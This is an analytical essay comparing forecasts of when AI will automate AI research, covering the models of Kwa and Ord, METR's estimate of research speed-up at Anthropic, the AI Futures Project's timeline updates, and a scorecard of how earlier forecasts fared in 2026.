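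Kwa deliberately made his model conservative by assuming that AI never automates the last few tasks and that nothing can substitute for them. Even so, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035 in most of the simulated runs. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

Both models treat improvement as continuous. Ord's paper of August 2026 asks what changes once you account for the time it takes to build each new system. He describes an explosion in four phases:

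1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each cycle of improvement, so growth is superexponential.
3. The cycles can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The deciding parameter is the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it stays above some minimum, ability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

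For example, suppose each cycle doubles ability, the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, ability becomes infinite after 60 months. If no cycle can take less than two months, ability never becomes infinite, but it can still grow explosively. Cycles shorten to two months after about 40 months, and ability then doubles every two months. By month 60, it has grown over a millionfold, compared with about a thousandfold if every cycle had taken six months.

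The minimum generation time depends on which improvement loop is driving progress. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. Outsiders can't work them out from benchmark scores, because a falling doubling time could come from shorter cycles or from bigger gains in each one. The ceiling in the last phase is just as uncertain. A shortage of training data could impose it well before AI reaches any theoretical limit of intelligence.

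### What forecasters expect

METR's November assessment of Anthropic moved several forecasts by years. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone on the AI Futures team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The team defines this roughly as AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if they were the best team in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

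They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by now | February 2027 |

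The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it appears. They rely heavily on Anthropic, through METR's estimate, the company's own data or what its staff say about themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

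The February date also depends heavily on the figure of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Raising even a 4% chance to 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times, so its evidence may well be weaker than that. The group's final forecast doesn't adopt the February date, but a model that gave such a low probability to a result that was then reported may not forecast the following year reliably.

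Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026).

Others moved less or started from a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence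 and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. According to Mother Jones, most people worried about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Naam thinks the charts behind the early dates are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. He accepts that AI is impressive and improving, but he thinks data from inside the companies should now replace extrapolated benchmarks.

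### Where the forecasts part

Much of the disagreement between Naam and the AI Futures Project comes from extrapolating different measures. Naam puts the horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes for 80% success on real research tasks. That horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach one month. Earlier estimates from OpenAI's published success rates put the doubling time at 3.5 or 19 months, depending on how one fits the curve. At those rates, agents would do one-month tasks with 80% reliability in mid-2029 or in 2041. Extrapolating the 50% horizon on METR's benchmark gives April 2027 for tasks of the same length.

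Forecasts also depend on how much skill at easily checked work carries over to other work. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are difficult but easy to check and need few new ideas, but he thought full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 was unlikely. Both forecasts can be right if choosing good research questions is a largely separate skill. Someone who expects that skill to improve along with coding should see the same long horizons as a sign that automation is close.

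The choice of curve affects forecasts for the next year less than forecasts for later years. In the examples above, steady and shrinking doubling times gave nearly the same date for one-month tasks but dates five months apart for one-year tasks. In the original AI Futures Model, the bend in the curve could make a difference of two decades.

Forecasters also disagree about how much research speeds up when labour increases. Cotra starts with a doubling of overall progress and works out how much labour it implies. Since the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and researchers matter equally for finding better algorithms, the increase in labour is the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about 10 because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

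Cotra's calculation depends on the exponent for labour, which she sets at 0.5. In Kwa's model it is at most 0.35. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 6 times the labour with Cotra's exponent, 14 times with the highest exponent in Kwa's range and about 75 times with one in the middle. So METR's estimate is hard to fit into Kwa's model. Either researchers' time matters more than he assumed, or AI is speeding up research in some way that the model leaves out, or METR's estimate is too high.

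A strong effect today doesn't guarantee an explosion. Ord discusses a simplified case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Growth then turns hyperbolic only if the benefit of extra researchers, $\lambda$, exceeds the growing difficulty of finding ideas, $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, progress explodes when $\beta$ is 0.6 but keeps slowing in percentage terms when $\beta$ is 0.8. Published estimates of such exponents are far too rough to distinguish these two cases.

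The timing of a slowdown in inputs such as money and chips matters mainly to forecasters who expect later dates. If AI can replace researchers in 2027, a shortage in 2029 comes too late to prevent it. If AI is instead on track to reach that milestone in 2032, several years of slower compute growth come first and could delay it further. Small disagreements about the next two years can therefore lead to large disagreements about when AI will reach the milestone.

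Some of the apparent disagreement arises only because forecasters define their milestones differently. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone to reach. Kwa's 99% automation is a third milestone, at which people would still do the last 1% of the work.

### How earlier forecasts did

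| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents doing tasks of months by late 2026 | About a working week at 50% success |
| An argument Greenblatt took seriously in early 2025 | An 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | About 40 hours by September |
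| Cotra, February 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 80 hours if the trend holds |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | Progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of an AI speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November | About 1.7 times, implied by METR's estimates |

*AI 2027* describes a scenario that not all its authors considered the most likely outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028, that the others' medians were later, and that readers could treat the story as a fast case near the 80th percentile. Progress on coding tasks was still well behind the scenario's curve. A rule of thumb based on ECI scores put the best models' horizon at about 9 hours at 80% success. Reaching a one-month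 horizon would take more than four further doublings, or about 15 months at the current pace. Naam puts the gap between the scenario and real research tasks at more than a hundredfold.

On other measures, the same scenario looks accurate or even slow. The AI Futures Project estimated that events up to early 2026 had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of that figure, and that AI had helped researchers only 17% as much as predicted. A member of the project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

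If both results are right, AI sped up research a great deal while agents' horizons were much shorter than the scenario required. Perhaps researchers get more from agents that need help than the scenario assumes, or perhaps METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. Either way, the scenario's link between task length and research speed, on which its later steps depend, has failed its first test.

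Cotra's January forecast shows how a sensible method can miss. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because growth might have sped up. Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 came out. After METR estimated its horizon, she guessed more than 100 hours for the kind of task METR uses, though she said METR's own tasks could probably no longer measure a horizon that long.

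The January median of 24 hours now looks too low by more than a factor of three. That is an error of about six months, because 80 hours is only 1.7 doublings above 24. Her revision will probably be close, though METR's new task set makes the comparison rough. She moved in the right direction, but on weak evidence, since METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

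Greenblatt's miss is less clear-cut. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's. Based on public models, the industry speed-up since late 2025 seems to be 1.3 to 1.6 times, which is closer to his forecast. He also had good reason to be wary, because he had looked back in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, on reasonable arguments for a big jump in 2025, and the jump hadn't happened. The doubling time that year was around 135 days, down from 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up without a big jump.

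Most of the 2026 forecasts in the table were too low, but that is a poor reason to shift the next one upward. The same people had recently erred in the other direction, and anyone who had corrected for the optimism of early 2025 would have done worse in 2026. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on *AI 2027*, several of the people who wrote it moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, reports that under the model they published in December 2025, automated coders would typically arrive in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his own median for automated coders from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

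The forecasting errors of 2026 also aren't independent. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project read each other's work and use METR's data, so a single unexpected development at Anthropic made all three forecasts too low. Together, the three errors provide little more evidence than one would.

These errors show that the stated ranges were too narrow. Cotra gave a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours, and agents had reached about that length three months before the deadline. A forecaster whose median moves by two or three years within one year should expect it to move again and give a range wide enough to allow for that.

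The forecasts that people can score so far concern benchmark results and modest speed-ups over a year or less, so they show little about whether AI will replace researchers in 2027. Nobody can yet check how well a model predicts full automation, and Kwa thinks even testing his model on past data is probably impossible, because AI did so little research before 2025.

A useful test of the feedback will come sooner. One version of the AI Futures Project's November calculation assumes that AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The added speed therefore grew from 20% to 70%, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it grows by the same factor in the next six months, the multiplier will be about 3.5 in May 2027, compared with about 1.7 if the feedback loop has stalled. METR's estimates are rough, but a second assessment at Anthropic would probably be enough to distinguish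 these outcomes.
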